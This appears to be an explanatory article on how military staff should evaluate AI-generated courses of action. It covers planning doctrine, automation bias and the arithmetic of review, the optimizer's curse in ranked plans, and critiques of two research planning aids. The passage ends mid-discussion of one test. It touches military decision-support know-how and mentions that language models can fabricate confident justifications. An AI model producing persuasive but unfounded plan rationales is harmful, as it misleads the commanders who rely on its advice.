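# How military operators should judge courses of action proposed by AI

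## How military staffs choose a course of action and where AI aids enter

A course of action (COA) is one complete option for carrying out a military mission that sets out who does what, where, when and why. Staff officers normally work out several, test them against what the enemy might do, and bring them to a commander, who picks one. Armed forces are now testing and fielding AI systems that do part of this work and propose COAs, often with reasons. Such a system is a decision aid (official texts often say "AI decision-support system"), which is software that provides information or proposes or ranks options while a person makes the decision. That person may be a watch officer with two minutes to decide or a general with two days. Here, "operator" means anyone who must accept, change or reject what the aid proposes.

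An operator can misjudge a plan proposed by AI in two ways, by accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. Knowing how staffs plan without AI helps explain how either error happens.

### The planning process

US Army staffs plan using the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP), which the Army's Combined Arms Center describes in its December 2020 staff reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*. The steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The Army has since published a separate planning manual, FM 5-0 (announced in the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*), but the process remains in use. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat operations, calls it the primary planning process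 for division staffs. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) follows much the same sequence, from mission analysis to the commander's decision on a COA.

In the first two steps, the staff defines the problem. Officers read the higher headquarters' order, describe the enemy and the terrain, list tasks and constraints, and draft a mission statement. They also divide up the available time. As a rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of it to subordinate units, which have less time to prepare if headquarters takes more than its share.

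In COA development, planners then turn the problem into options. They sketch the ground, place the enemy on it, decide which action will accomplish the mission directly, and assign forces to that action first. Their rules of thumb are three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack and one defender to three attackers for a deliberate defence. The guide warns that such comparisons are "subjective at best", because a ratio leaves out morale, leadership and the state of the equipment. Planners then brief the commander, who may keep, alter, merge or reject the options.

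COA analysis, the fourth step, is usually a war game. The friendly side describes its action for a set period, the intelligence officer plays the enemy's reaction, the friendly side adjusts, and the officer in charge decides the result. The most common way to decide already uses a calculator, which takes each side's combat power and returns relative strength and estimated casualties. The officer then adjusts the result for factors the calculator leaves out.

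All this is slow. The guide allots a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to lay out the starting positions, the same for the first turn, and half an hour for each further turn. In three hours, the staff can therefore play four or five turns of a single COA. The staff doesn't compare COAs until step five, the commander approves one in step six, and the written order follows.

Staffs under pressure tend to skip testing their courses of action (COAs). Harrell reports that in division exercises, plans typically went straight from COA development to targeting, without COA analysis. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell can complete the steps in about two days, but cannot do so every day, especially for several COAs. Much of AI's appeal comes from this shortage of time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) lists the attractions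 as a faster tempo, more COAs and a lighter mental load on commander and staff.

### What a plan must pass

The Army screens every course of action with five questions, and any that fails one must be revised or dropped. The failures below are invented, except for the fuel figure, which comes from an example in the guide.

| Criterion | Question | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the unit do it with what it has? | The attack needs two days of manoeuvre and the brigade has fuel for one. |
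| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | The brigade takes a minor crossroads and loses the battalion it needs for tomorrow's main attack. |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? | The unit destroys the enemy on a hill, but its mission was to open a road for aid convoys, and the road stays shut. |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Option B is option A with a start time half an hour later. |
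| Complete | Does it cover the problem from start to finish? | The plan seizes a bridge and contains nothing on holding it. |

The US Marines use the same five words with small differences. In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, "feasible" includes time and space, and "suitable" means only that the COA accomplishes the task and purpose, with no mention of law or ethics. An operator who reads "suitable" on a screen would want to know which meaning the software's designers intended. Distinguishability differs from the other four criteria because it applies to a set of options, so it cannot be used to judge a lone proposal. A set of twenty machine-made variants of one idea would fail it.

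A COA can pass the screen without being the best one. When researchers ask officers to rate AI-generated plans, they often ask about viability, meaning whether the rater thinks a COA could be carried out and is tactically sound. A viable COA may still be worse than its rivals, or lose. Marine Corps University's teaching module *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria* explains that, to be adopted, a COA must also hold up against a second set of criteria, which come from the commander. In one example from the Army guide, staffs measure tempo as the hours the enemy needs to reach a given line; the benchmark is three hours, and longer is better. The staff proposes such criteria during mission analysis, before it has any COA to favour. Barton's *MDMP & Risk* (2025) also gives avoiding bias as the reason to start early, and proposes setting each benchmark by the risk behind it. If the enemy reserve will probably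 arrive in 30 minutes, the benchmark for having a hasty defence in place is 30 minutes.

### Facts and planning assumptions

Staffs never know everything they need to plan, so doctrine lets them fill the gaps with assumptions. Each assumption must be likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. Leaders then treat it as a fact while the staff keeps trying to confirm or refute it. For the purpose of judging a proposal, a planning assumption is anything unproved that the plan takes as true and that would change the plan if it were false.

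Assumptions tend to contain other assumptions. In the Army guide's example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the continental United States will be available in 30 days. That depends on further assumptions about preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather, and enemy interference. Barton complains that staffs list whatever they don't know as an assumption, and would keep only those that pose a challenge or an opportunity.

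Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, another teaching module, tells planners to record their assumptions and, where possible, send them to higher headquarters so that the commander there understands the risk a subordinate is accepting. The module explains that operation orders leave assumptions out because "assumptions become risk during execution". According to Harrell, the cell that plans a division's next fight is responsible for using reports and reconnaissance to confirm each assumption as fact or discard it.

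Staffs can assign reconnaissance tasks and prepare fallback plans only for assumptions that somebody has written down. This is presumably why the Army guide rates an unstated assumption as often more dangerous than even a stated one that turns out wrong. AI aids make the problem worse because an assumption can enter a machine's plan through old data, a default setting or a loosely worded request, without any officer having chosen it.

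### Where an aid can enter

An AI aid can summarise the situation during mission analysis, generate options during course of action (COA) development, simulate them during COA analysis, rank them during comparison, or generate arguments for one when the commander decides. An agentic system, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools, may do all of these in one run, and it often keeps memory between runs.

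The risks differ from step to step. Faults in the inputs carry over into a summary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to uneven sensor coverage and enemy deception as sources of skewed military data. An error at this stage is hard to catch later because, in the Army guide, the staff's picture of enemy and terrain is the assumption on which the rest of the plan is based. For simulation, CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, which lack both accurate models and directly observed data. A forecast of when a shell will land therefore deserves more confidence than a forecast of when an enemy commander will commit the reserve, though the two may look alike on screen.

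Ranking courses of action requires weighting the criteria, and someone has to choose the weights. If they come with the software, the staff loses the safeguard of settling the criteria before seeing the options, unless the commander can inspect and reset the weights. Gallitelli worries that staffs will rely too heavily on whatever an aid can count. Vietnam is the warning case. The Pentagon tracked progress there by enemy dead, units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

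AI aids have most recently entered the process by writing arguments. CSET cautions that large language models can present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. Under the Army's war-game rules, officers should not defend a COA merely because they developed it, or reach a conclusion early and then collect facts to support it. An aid that generates a COA and then the case for it comes close to breaking both rules, and the staff may not notice.

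An operator who uses an AI aid writes less and reviews more. The Army designed its process so that each step deepens the staff's grasp of the situation, and it wants the officers who built a COA to war-game it. An operator who receives a finished plan misses the drafting that would have shown its weaknesses. Reviewing has its own strengths, however, and Harrell favours handing a plan from one cell to another because fresh readers ask questions and find flaws that the planners stopped seeing after days with the same problem. But that handover takes place face to face over a map, with the planners there to answer. How well an aid can replace them depends on whether it gives the operator real access to its sources and assumptions.

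The operator also needs to know in which conditions the aid has a record of performing well. The operating context is the mission, terrain, enemy, data feeds, time available and rules in force when the aid is used. The tested envelope is the range of conditions for which there is evidence of how the aid performs. CSET notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The tested envelope can be narrower than the range of conditions in the training data, since developers may train a system on conditions in which nobody has measured its advice.

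### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is an attitude towards the aid, and reliance is what the operator does with its advice. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) define trust in AI as holding certain expectations about its performance without supposing that it has motives. They add that most definitions of trust involve vulnerability, so trust requires that something be at risk. An operator can trust an aid without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A tired officer may follow an aid he distrusts because the order is due in ten minutes, while another may overrule an aid he trusts because of local knowledge.

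Calibrated reliance means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right or better than the alternative.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Calibrated reliance | Algorithm aversion |
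| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Calibrated reliance |

An operator's rate of agreement with an aid is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two operators each accept 80 of its proposals. The first accepts the 80 good ones and rejects the 20 bad ones. The second chooses without regard to quality, and so on average accepts 16 bad proposals and rejects 16 good ones.

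A staff can seldom check whether a COA was the right one, because it sees how the chosen plan turned out but never how the others would have. In practice, advice is right if following it is better than what the staff would otherwise have done in the time it had.

Accepting a bad plan from an AI aid and rejecting a good one can both get soldiers killed. In Barton's training example, an armoured battalion is breaching an obstacle, and a battalion-sized counterattack is due within thirty minutes of the start. If the aid's plan assumes the counterattack will take an hour and the operator accepts it, the enemy arrives while tanks and engineers are still bunched at the breach with no defence in place. The same happens if the aid correctly assumes thirty minutes but the staff rejects that plan for one based on their own guess of an hour. Needless rejection does harm even when the staff's own plan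 is sound, because redoing the work takes hours that subordinate units need to prepare.

CSET recommends that units document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Such a log will reveal automation bias far more readily than algorithm aversion, unless units also record the advice they turned down. Investigators can reconstruct what happened after a unit followed a bad plan, but when a staff discards a good plan, the file is usually deleted.

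## Theories of when to rely on a machine's advice

Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators accepted bad machine advice and rejected good advice decades before planning staffs had AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research from many fields, describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

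Theories from that research carry over to military planning, but failures there can be harder to spot. An operator can tell from a gauge that a pump controller has failed, whereas a flawed plan may look fine until a unit carries it out.

### Which parts of the work the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each type to a different level. The levels for decisions come from an older ten-point scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it lists the options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and carries it out unless the person vetoes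 it in time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

The model's primary criteria for evaluating a design are its effects on users' mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

An aid that proposes a COA for approval sits near the middle of the decision scale, so an armed force can truthfully say that a person decides. But many such aids also gather the reports and build the picture of the enemy, which puts them high on the scale for the first two types of work. An operator who checks the plan against the picture is then comparing two products of the same machine. If the aid has put an enemy battalion on the wrong side of a river, the plan will rely on the same wrong position, and the comparison won't reveal the error. The operator would be much safer with an aid at the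 same decision level that used a picture the staff had drawn up.

The model also implies that saving labour has a drawback, since staff officers no longer learn the situation by drafting the plan. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its design standard that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively". It therefore tells designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation, and clicking "approve" hardly counts as one.

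Critics object that a single scale of automation levels makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. A commander who sets the criteria and has an automated aid generate ten plans based on them may have more control than one who waits for a tired staff to produce two. Sheridan himself was concerned about how seriously people took the published levels. The levels help identify where a risk lies, but they don't predict whether a particular operator will accept a particular bad plan.

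### Trust that follows capability

Lee and See focus on trust, which guides an operator's reliance on a machine along with workload, time and the operator's confidence in their own ability. Researchers still start from this account, as in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent paper on AI agents.

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well an operator's trust fits a machine. Calibration is how well the amount of trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's capability; when resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely reduces trust. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the machine at the right moment. An officer whose trust is highly specific might accept an aid's road-march timings but doubt its forecast of enemy reserves, and might doubt the timings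 too once the bridge data are a day old.

Three kinds of information support trust in a machine: its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). For an AI used in command, Balis and O'Neill add its inputs and the organisation around it, and they consider the organisation the hardest to get right.

Operators have unusually little information about how well a planning aid performs. An operator can watch a pump controller run through thousands of cycles, but a division staff approves few major plans, and no two are alike. The staff will therefore tend to base its trust on the aid's stated purpose, how its reasoning looks, and what other units say about it. Such talk has measurable effects. People normally respond more slowly to an alarm that is often false, but in one experiment cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated the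 false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

Their account yields several more predictions for a planning aid:

- A staff that distrusts the aid won't use it, so it gathers no evidence that could change its mind. Early failures do lasting damage, and trust recovers slowly even when the machine improves.
- Operators can live with a fault they know about. In the studies reviewed, a small unpredictable fault hurt trust more than a large constant one. If an aid always underestimates bridging time by two hours, the staff adds two hours. If it occasionally gets the fuel state wrong, the staff has to check the fuel state every time.
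- Confident people reject more. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors cost it more trust among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in a strange one.

The last result is worrying for expeditionary forces. Officers will probably be more willing to defer to an aid abroad than on home training areas, even though conditions abroad are more likely to fall outside the range in which it was tested.

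### The arithmetic of review

Some simple algebra shows which of these properties matters most. Call a proposal valid if the operator would be right to accept it. An aid makes 1,000 proposals, of which a share p are valid. The operator accepts valid proposals at rate h and invalid ones at rate f. The accepted pile then holds 1,000 × p × h valid plans and 1,000 × (1 − p) × f invalid ones. Dividing the valid plans by the whole pile gives

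valid share of accepted plans = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table sets h at 0.9 and p at either 0.70 or 0.97. Both values of p are close to figures from trials of AI-generated plans, though those trials measured viability, a weaker standard than validity as defined here. The higher value of f, 0.6, is the bottom of the 60 to 80 per cent range that *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) gives for acceptance of wrong advice.

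| Valid share of proposals (p) | Invalid plans accepted (f) | Valid plans let through, per 1,000 proposals | Invalid plans let through, per 1,000 proposals | Valid share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 873 | 18 | 98% |
| 0.97 | 0.2 | 873 | 6 | 99% |

With the weaker aid, a reviewer who catches most bad plans raises the valid share from 78 to 91 per cent. With the stronger aid, the valid share hardly changes, so a unit that tracked only that figure would see little wrong with its review even at f = 0.6, when 18 of the 30 bad plans still pass.

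Equivalently, the odds that an accepted plan is valid equal the aid's own odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by h / f. The reviewer affects the quality of accepted plans only through the ratio h / f. An operator who accepts nine in ten plans, valid or not, and one who accepts three in ten, valid or not, both have a ratio of 1. With the weaker aid, 70 per cent of the plans each accepts are therefore valid, but the second operator rejects more plans.

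An operator's general level of trust affects how many plans are accepted, good and bad alike, but doesn't improve their quality. Becoming stricter helps only an operator who can already tell good plans from bad to some degree, because the doubtful ones are then rejected first. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent, so a trusting disposition evidently didn't stop people from noticing faults.

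The same arithmetic supports Lee and See's suggestion that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice. Suppose 85 per cent of a complex aid's plans are valid, but its operators pass 60 per cent of the bad ones because they can't follow its reasoning. A simpler aid's plans are valid 80 per cent of the time, and its operators pass only 20 per cent of the bad ones. If operators accept 90 per cent of the good plans from either aid (h = 0.9), then out of every 1,000 plans proposed, they put 90 bad plans into action with the complex aid and 40 with the simpler one. They also put 45 fewer good plans into action with the simpler aid.

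However, an aid that really is 97 per cent valid lets through 30 bad plans per 1,000 with no review, half as many as the weaker aid with the sharper reviewer. If armed forces could count on 97 per cent wherever they fought, improving the aid would beat improving the operator. But p is known only for the conditions in which someone measured it, and f can change too. Headquarters staff always have other tasks during a battle. Lee and See report that people who watched highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same result with experienced pilots and with rarer faults.

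### Why the top-ranked plan disappoints

So far, this section has considered one proposal at a time. An aid that ranks many options introduces a statistical problem that can mislead even staff who read the scores correctly.

A model's score for a plan combines the plan's true value with some error. Ranking plans by score favours good plans, but also plans whose scores were raised by error. The top-ranked plan is therefore worse, on average, than its score suggests, even if the model has no bias on any single plan. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 paper.

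Suppose three courses of action all deserve 60 points out of 100, and the errors in the aid's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The highest of the three scores will average 68.5, even though that plan is no better than the other two. If the staff asks for thirty such options, the top score will average about 80. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, puts the gap for thirty options at about two standard deviations. The commander sees a plan that seems 20 points better than a typical one, but only because of errors in the scores.

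Real differences between the plans shrink the effect but don't remove it. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives figures for three options. If the true values are 50, 60 and 70, with the same error, the aid ranks the best plan first 73 per cent of the time, and the top-ranked plan's true value is on average 5.4 points below its score. If the plans are 20 points apart, the aid ranks the best one first 92 per cent of the time, and the average shortfall is 2.1 points. A simulation error had made the effect look too small in the original paper, which gave 2.2 points instead of 5.4 for the first case.

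The remedy is to pull each score towards the average for plans of its kind, more strongly when the score is less certain. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a separate paper a year later used the same family of methods, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose the true values of past plans averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 10. A conventional attack scores 72, with an error of about 5 because the model has seen many like it. An unorthodox one scores 80, with an error of about 15. Each plan keeps a fraction of its distance from 60, equal to the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the plan's error.

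- Conventional plan: 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80, so the adjusted score is 60 + 0.80 × 12 = 69.6.
- Unorthodox plan: 100 / (100 + 225) = 0.31, so the adjusted score is 60 + 0.31 × 20 = about 66.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse can reverse the order of two plans when one score is more uncertain than the other. When every score is equally uncertain, the order stays the same, so the curse alone is no reason to prefer the second-ranked plan. It is still a reason to expect less from the first plan and to keep a larger reserve.

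Few staffs will have good enough records of past plans to supply these numbers, and the assumption that errors are independent fails for war models. If a simulator underestimates the time a river crossing takes, every plan that uses the crossing will look better than it should, and a search through hundreds of options will tend to favor the plans that benefit most from the error. Asking for more options makes this worse. It is sensible to identify what the top-ranked plan has that the second lacks, and to check that first.

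### A good plan that looks wrong, a bad plan that looks right

The optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust a plan that looks far better than the alternatives. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue nearly the opposite. In 1863, General Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory to take Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman thought the plan was reckless but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair compare this to move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Go masters first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair conclude that the more creative a machine's plan is, the less a commander will understand it, and that demanding an explanation may produce only a comforting story with little connection to the actual computation.

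Rejecting every plan that looks wrong can mean losing many good ones. The sharper reviewer in the table rejects 10 per cent of valid plans and 80 per cent of invalid ones. If 97 per cent of the aid's plans are valid, that reviewer rejects 97 good plans and 24 bad ones per 1,000, so about four rejections in five are mistakes. If only 70 per cent are valid, the reviewer rejects 70 good plans and 240 bad ones, and more than three rejections in four are correct. An expert's sense that something is wrong should therefore count for less when the aid has an excellent record in the current conditions, and for much more otherwise.

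The analogy with Go also fails here. AlphaGo trained on the same game it had to play, with fixed rules, all the stones visible and an undisputed result. No planning aid has trained on the war it will advise on, and its simulated enemy is only a guess at the real one. Grant is also a selected case, because reckless-looking plans are remembered as genius only if they worked. Hill and Blair point out that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, which amounts to a performance record he could use in addition to the plan.

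Grant's plan could also be understood. It looked wrong largely because of supply, and a staff can investigate whether an army can feed itself for some weeks without its depots. Many surprising plans probably rest on a few such points. If the operator can find the assumption that separates the aid's view from the expert's, the disagreement is no longer a matter of taste, because reconnaissance or a logistics officer can check the assumption. A plan is harder to judge when its merit lies in thousands of small interactions that nobody can isolate, and the operator then has to rely on the aid's track record.

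Hill and Blair propose a remedy borrowed from the artillery, which fires only when independently calculated solutions agree within tolerance. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem, pass on what they agree on, and refer disagreements to a human. The benefit depends on how separate the systems are. If each of two aids endorses a bad plan 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both endorse it 4 per cent of the time. If they share training data and sensor feeds, the figure could stay close to 20 per cent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat list this sameness, which they call algorithmic monoculture, among the main dangers of AI in command. The other systems may also well fail to endorse a plan as original as move 37, in which case the commander would still have to judge it.

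Operators may also make the opposite mistake and trust a bad plan because it reads well. Lee and See collected evidence that surface features raise trust even when they have no link to what a system can do. A research article seemed more trustworthy when it included a formal photograph of the author. People relied more on a target-cueing aid when its imagery was more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. These studies predate language models, but the same mechanism readily applies to them. A clear, well-organised order from a staff officer is some evidence that the officer has thought the problem through, but a language model writes clearly whether or not the plan is sound, so its clarity is much weaker evidence of a good plan.

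Polish of this kind raises both h and f in the formula. Suppose it raises the acceptance rate from 0.9 to 0.98 for valid plans and from 0.6 to 0.9 for invalid ones. If 70 per cent of the aid's plans are valid, the valid share of accepted plans falls from 78 to 72 per cent, barely above the 70 per cent that operators would get by accepting every plan without review. They would report more trust in the aid but be worse at rejecting its invalid plans.

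Presentation can also help if it varies with reliability. In one signal-detection task, the display varied the brightness of sources according to their reliability, and people gave the more reliable ones more weight. A planning aid could similarly mark which parts of a COA rest on confirmed reports and which on inference. Clear writing also helps, because faults in a clearly written plan are easier to find if someone is looking for them.

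The argument about fluency applies more widely today than the argument for deferring to an alien plan, because it applies to any aid that writes well, not just those with a strong record in matching conditions.

### Whether routine use wears down judgement

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that using an AI aid changes the operator's skill, which the theories above treat as fixed. They start from Clausewitz's *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Clausewitz thought this ability was partly a gift, but one that experience, education and repeated practice develop. On this view, an officer who spends a career approving machine plans loses that practice and never develops the judgement needed to overrule the machine. A study of today's operators can find that human and machine do better together and still miss this damage, because those operators learned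 to plan without the aid.

Evidence from other fields gives the argument some support. The FAA standard warns that less active involvement may slow users' responses in an emergency and, in the long term, erode their knowledge and skills. No one can yet make a much stronger claim about commanders. Showing that AI aids erode command judgement would take years of comparing officers who planned with them and officers who planned without, followed by a test of both groups without the aids.

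The reply is that the loss depends on how armies train. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at spotting later failures. Air traffic controllers who learned when a decision aid was reliable came to trust it more appropriately. Pilots who knew that a predictor of aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between it and the raw data. All of these people kept using the automation, with the benefit of either practice or better information about where it failed.

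An aid could even give officers more practice than they get now. A staff that has time to war-game only four or five turns of one course of action could use the aid to play several to the end, lose some of them, and find out why. Expert intuition seems to grow in settings like this, where failure is safe and people learn whether their plan worked. The danger is that the results come from a simulator, so where it is wrong about combat, officers may learn the wrong lessons.

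Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would also keep using AI, but they want academies to make officers write out the reasoning behind a decision, to have colleagues attack it, and to keep a log of suspected bias and a way of working without the machine. Balis and O'Neill similarly want commanders who understand an aid well enough to work with it and to challenge it. All of this takes hours, although the main argument for using an aid is that it saves time.

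A unit may find it hard to tell whether its officers are checking the AI's plans carefully enough. Suppose that over several years they go from accepting 20 per cent of bad plans to accepting 60 per cent. While 97 per cent of the AI's plans are valid, they accept only 12 more bad plans per 1,000 proposed, which few headquarters would notice. If the unit then deploys somewhere the AI handles badly and validity drops to 70 per cent, the officers will accept 180 bad plans per 1,000, compared with 60 at their earlier rate. A unit could measure this change before deploying by inserting known bad plans into exercises and counting how many its officers approve.

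## How AI aids produce a plan and the case for it

A unit can measure how many bad plans its officers miss by planting some in an exercise, but this won't show where the officers should have looked. That depends on how the aid makes its plans. Some aids search through thousands of possible plans and score each one in a simulation. Others use a language model to write a plan from a description of the mission. Both methods rely on assumptions at almost every step, and the finished plan seldom lists them.

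### Searching with a simulator

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen et al., 2025) describes a search-based aid from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that advises a defender on where to place up to 16 platoons to stop an enemy battalion advancing across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje in Sweden. The map has 14 "boxes" where fighting can take place, with roads between them, and a plan starts as a list of which platoon goes to which box. This rules out some tactics. For example, the aid can't recommend an ambush between boxes, because a platoon that meets the enemy on the road before reaching its box has made an illegal move, which brings a severe penalty.

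Sixteen platoons can occupy 14 boxes in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, far too many to test. The program simulates 256 placements spread across the possibilities and ranks them. It then creates new placements by moving a single platoon, usually to a nearby box, or by mixing two existing placements. It draws mostly on those that scored well. Each new placement joins the pool and the worst one drops out. The search stops after 17 consecutive rounds without a new entry in the top 40. With ten platoons, the program tests about 4,500 placements in about seven and a half minutes. If platoons of the same type are interchangeable, ten platoons have some 21 million distinct placements, so the top-ranked plan is the best of a small sample.

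Each enemy platoon in the simulation follows a route logged during a 2003 demonstration of intelligence software, which involved no combat. It keeps to that route until it is destroyed, whatever happens to the other platoons. Whenever defending platoons win a fight, the program tries up to 40 random redeployments for each survivor and continues with the one that turns out best. A plan is therefore scored as if the enemy never reacts and the defender knows where the enemy will go next.

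Schubert and colleagues leave out terrain and weather and assume that every defending platoon drives at 30 km/h. Each type of battalion has a fixed combat value, which is 1.0 for the defender's infantry in American M2 Bradleys and 0.65 for the enemy's infantry in Russian BMP-3s. A platoon has a sixteenth of its battalion's value. Tables based on historical data give each side's losses according to the ratio of strengths and the type of attack and defence. The fight continues in rounds until one side falls to 30 per cent of its initial value and drops out.

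Some entries in the loss table look odd. When red attacks a prepared blue force twice its strength, red loses 65 per cent in a round, but when the blue force is three times its strength, red loses only 30 per cent. When blue attacks a prepared red force twice its strength, blue loses 20 per cent, although only the colours have changed. A staff officer might query the 65 per cent figure, but a search program will use it as given and tend to favour placements that produce two-to-one fights.

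The program also uses a table to calculate the length of a fight, dividing the width of the box by an advance rate that historians worked out for whole divisions. An armoured division advances 4 km a day against intense resistance from a hasty defence, so a fight across a one-kilometre box lasts six hours. The same fight lasts twelve hours against a prepared defence. The length of the fight determines which other platoons arrive in time to join it.

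### How the score defines a good plan

Schubert and colleagues have three aims, in order of priority: to let as little of the enemy force through as possible, to limit their own losses and to inflict losses on the enemy. They give these aims weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving out the starting strengths, which are the same for every plan, the score is

score = 1.1 × enemy strength left − 0.2 × own strength left

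and the lowest score wins. Despite the order of priority, a weighted sum lets one aim buy off another. An intact BMP-3 platoon has a strength of 0.65 / 16, or about 0.041, so letting one through adds 0.045 to the score. Saving 0.22 of the defender's own strength cancels that out, which is about three and a half Bradley platoons.

Two invented plans for a ten-platoon defence show the effect:

| | Enemy strength left | Own strength left | Score (weight 0.2) | Score (weight 0.1) |
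|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** stops every enemy platoon at heavy cost | 0 | 0.10 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| **Plan B** lets one intact platoon through and saves more of the force | 0.041 | 0.35 | −0.025 | +0.010 |

The aid would recommend plan B. It would also present B as a victory, because the researchers treat any score below zero as a win for the defender. If the weight on the defender's own strength were 0.1, plan A would come first and B would count as a defeat. B might well suit a commander who has to fight again tomorrow, but it would not suit one guarding the division's only bridge, whose mission the formula leaves out.

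In the researchers' own runs, seven platoons were the fewest that could stop the enemy. The recommended plan sends one infantry platoon forward to delay the attack, puts five in a single box for the main fight and places a tank platoon in a third box. By the aid's combat values, these seven have nearly 60 per cent of the attacker's strength. If a Bradley platoon were worth no more than a BMP-3 platoon, the seven would have about 40 per cent, and the plan might fail. Even with the aid's values, the margin is thin. The program sorted its seven-platoon plans into 51 groups of similar plans, and only two groups contained any plan that won.

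The grouping is useful because it gives the commander options that differ. Schubert and colleagues worry that a commander who can only accept or reject a single answer may ignore the system. The operator can also replay the simulated battle and see where it turned. But the researchers tested the aid only inside its own simulation, so their results show how well the search finds plans with low scores, but not whether a low score means a good defence of Rådmansö.

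### A language model that writes the orders

In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory used a language model instead. Their system sent its requests to GPT-4 Turbo, or to a version of GPT-4 that could also read a map image. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. The prompt is still worth reading closely, because they published all of it and it contains most of the assumptions.

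The test scenario is an attack by 16 friendly units on 17 enemy units across a river. The prompt includes:

- **The mission.** The text tells the model to cross "via multiple bridges", destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. That excludes a single concentrated crossing, or a plan that goes around some of the enemy.
- **The terrain.** The text version describes a river and four bridges, with the coordinates where each bridge ends. It contains nothing about how much weight a bridge can carry.
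- **The enemy.** The model receives the type and exact position of every hostile unit, straight from the game software. A real staff would have to treat many of those positions as planning assumptions.
- **Doctrine.** Five sentences name six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, with no guidance on when to use each.
- **Possible orders.** Each unit gets one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit.

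The last item limits the plans most. Neither command has a start time, so the model can't hold a unit back until another has taken a bridge. Gallitelli expects doctrine in the prompt to keep plans in line with standard principles and to make their quality less dependent on individual planners. Five sentences seem too few for that. One instruction in them, that commanders use forms of manoeuvre to orient on the enemy and not on terrain, could still push a plan in a particular direction.

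### What the test measured

Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with game units representing tanks, infantry and aircraft. Enemy ground units moved to fixed positions at three crossings, and an enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each one ten times. Since the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 runs for each version amount to little more than five independent results.

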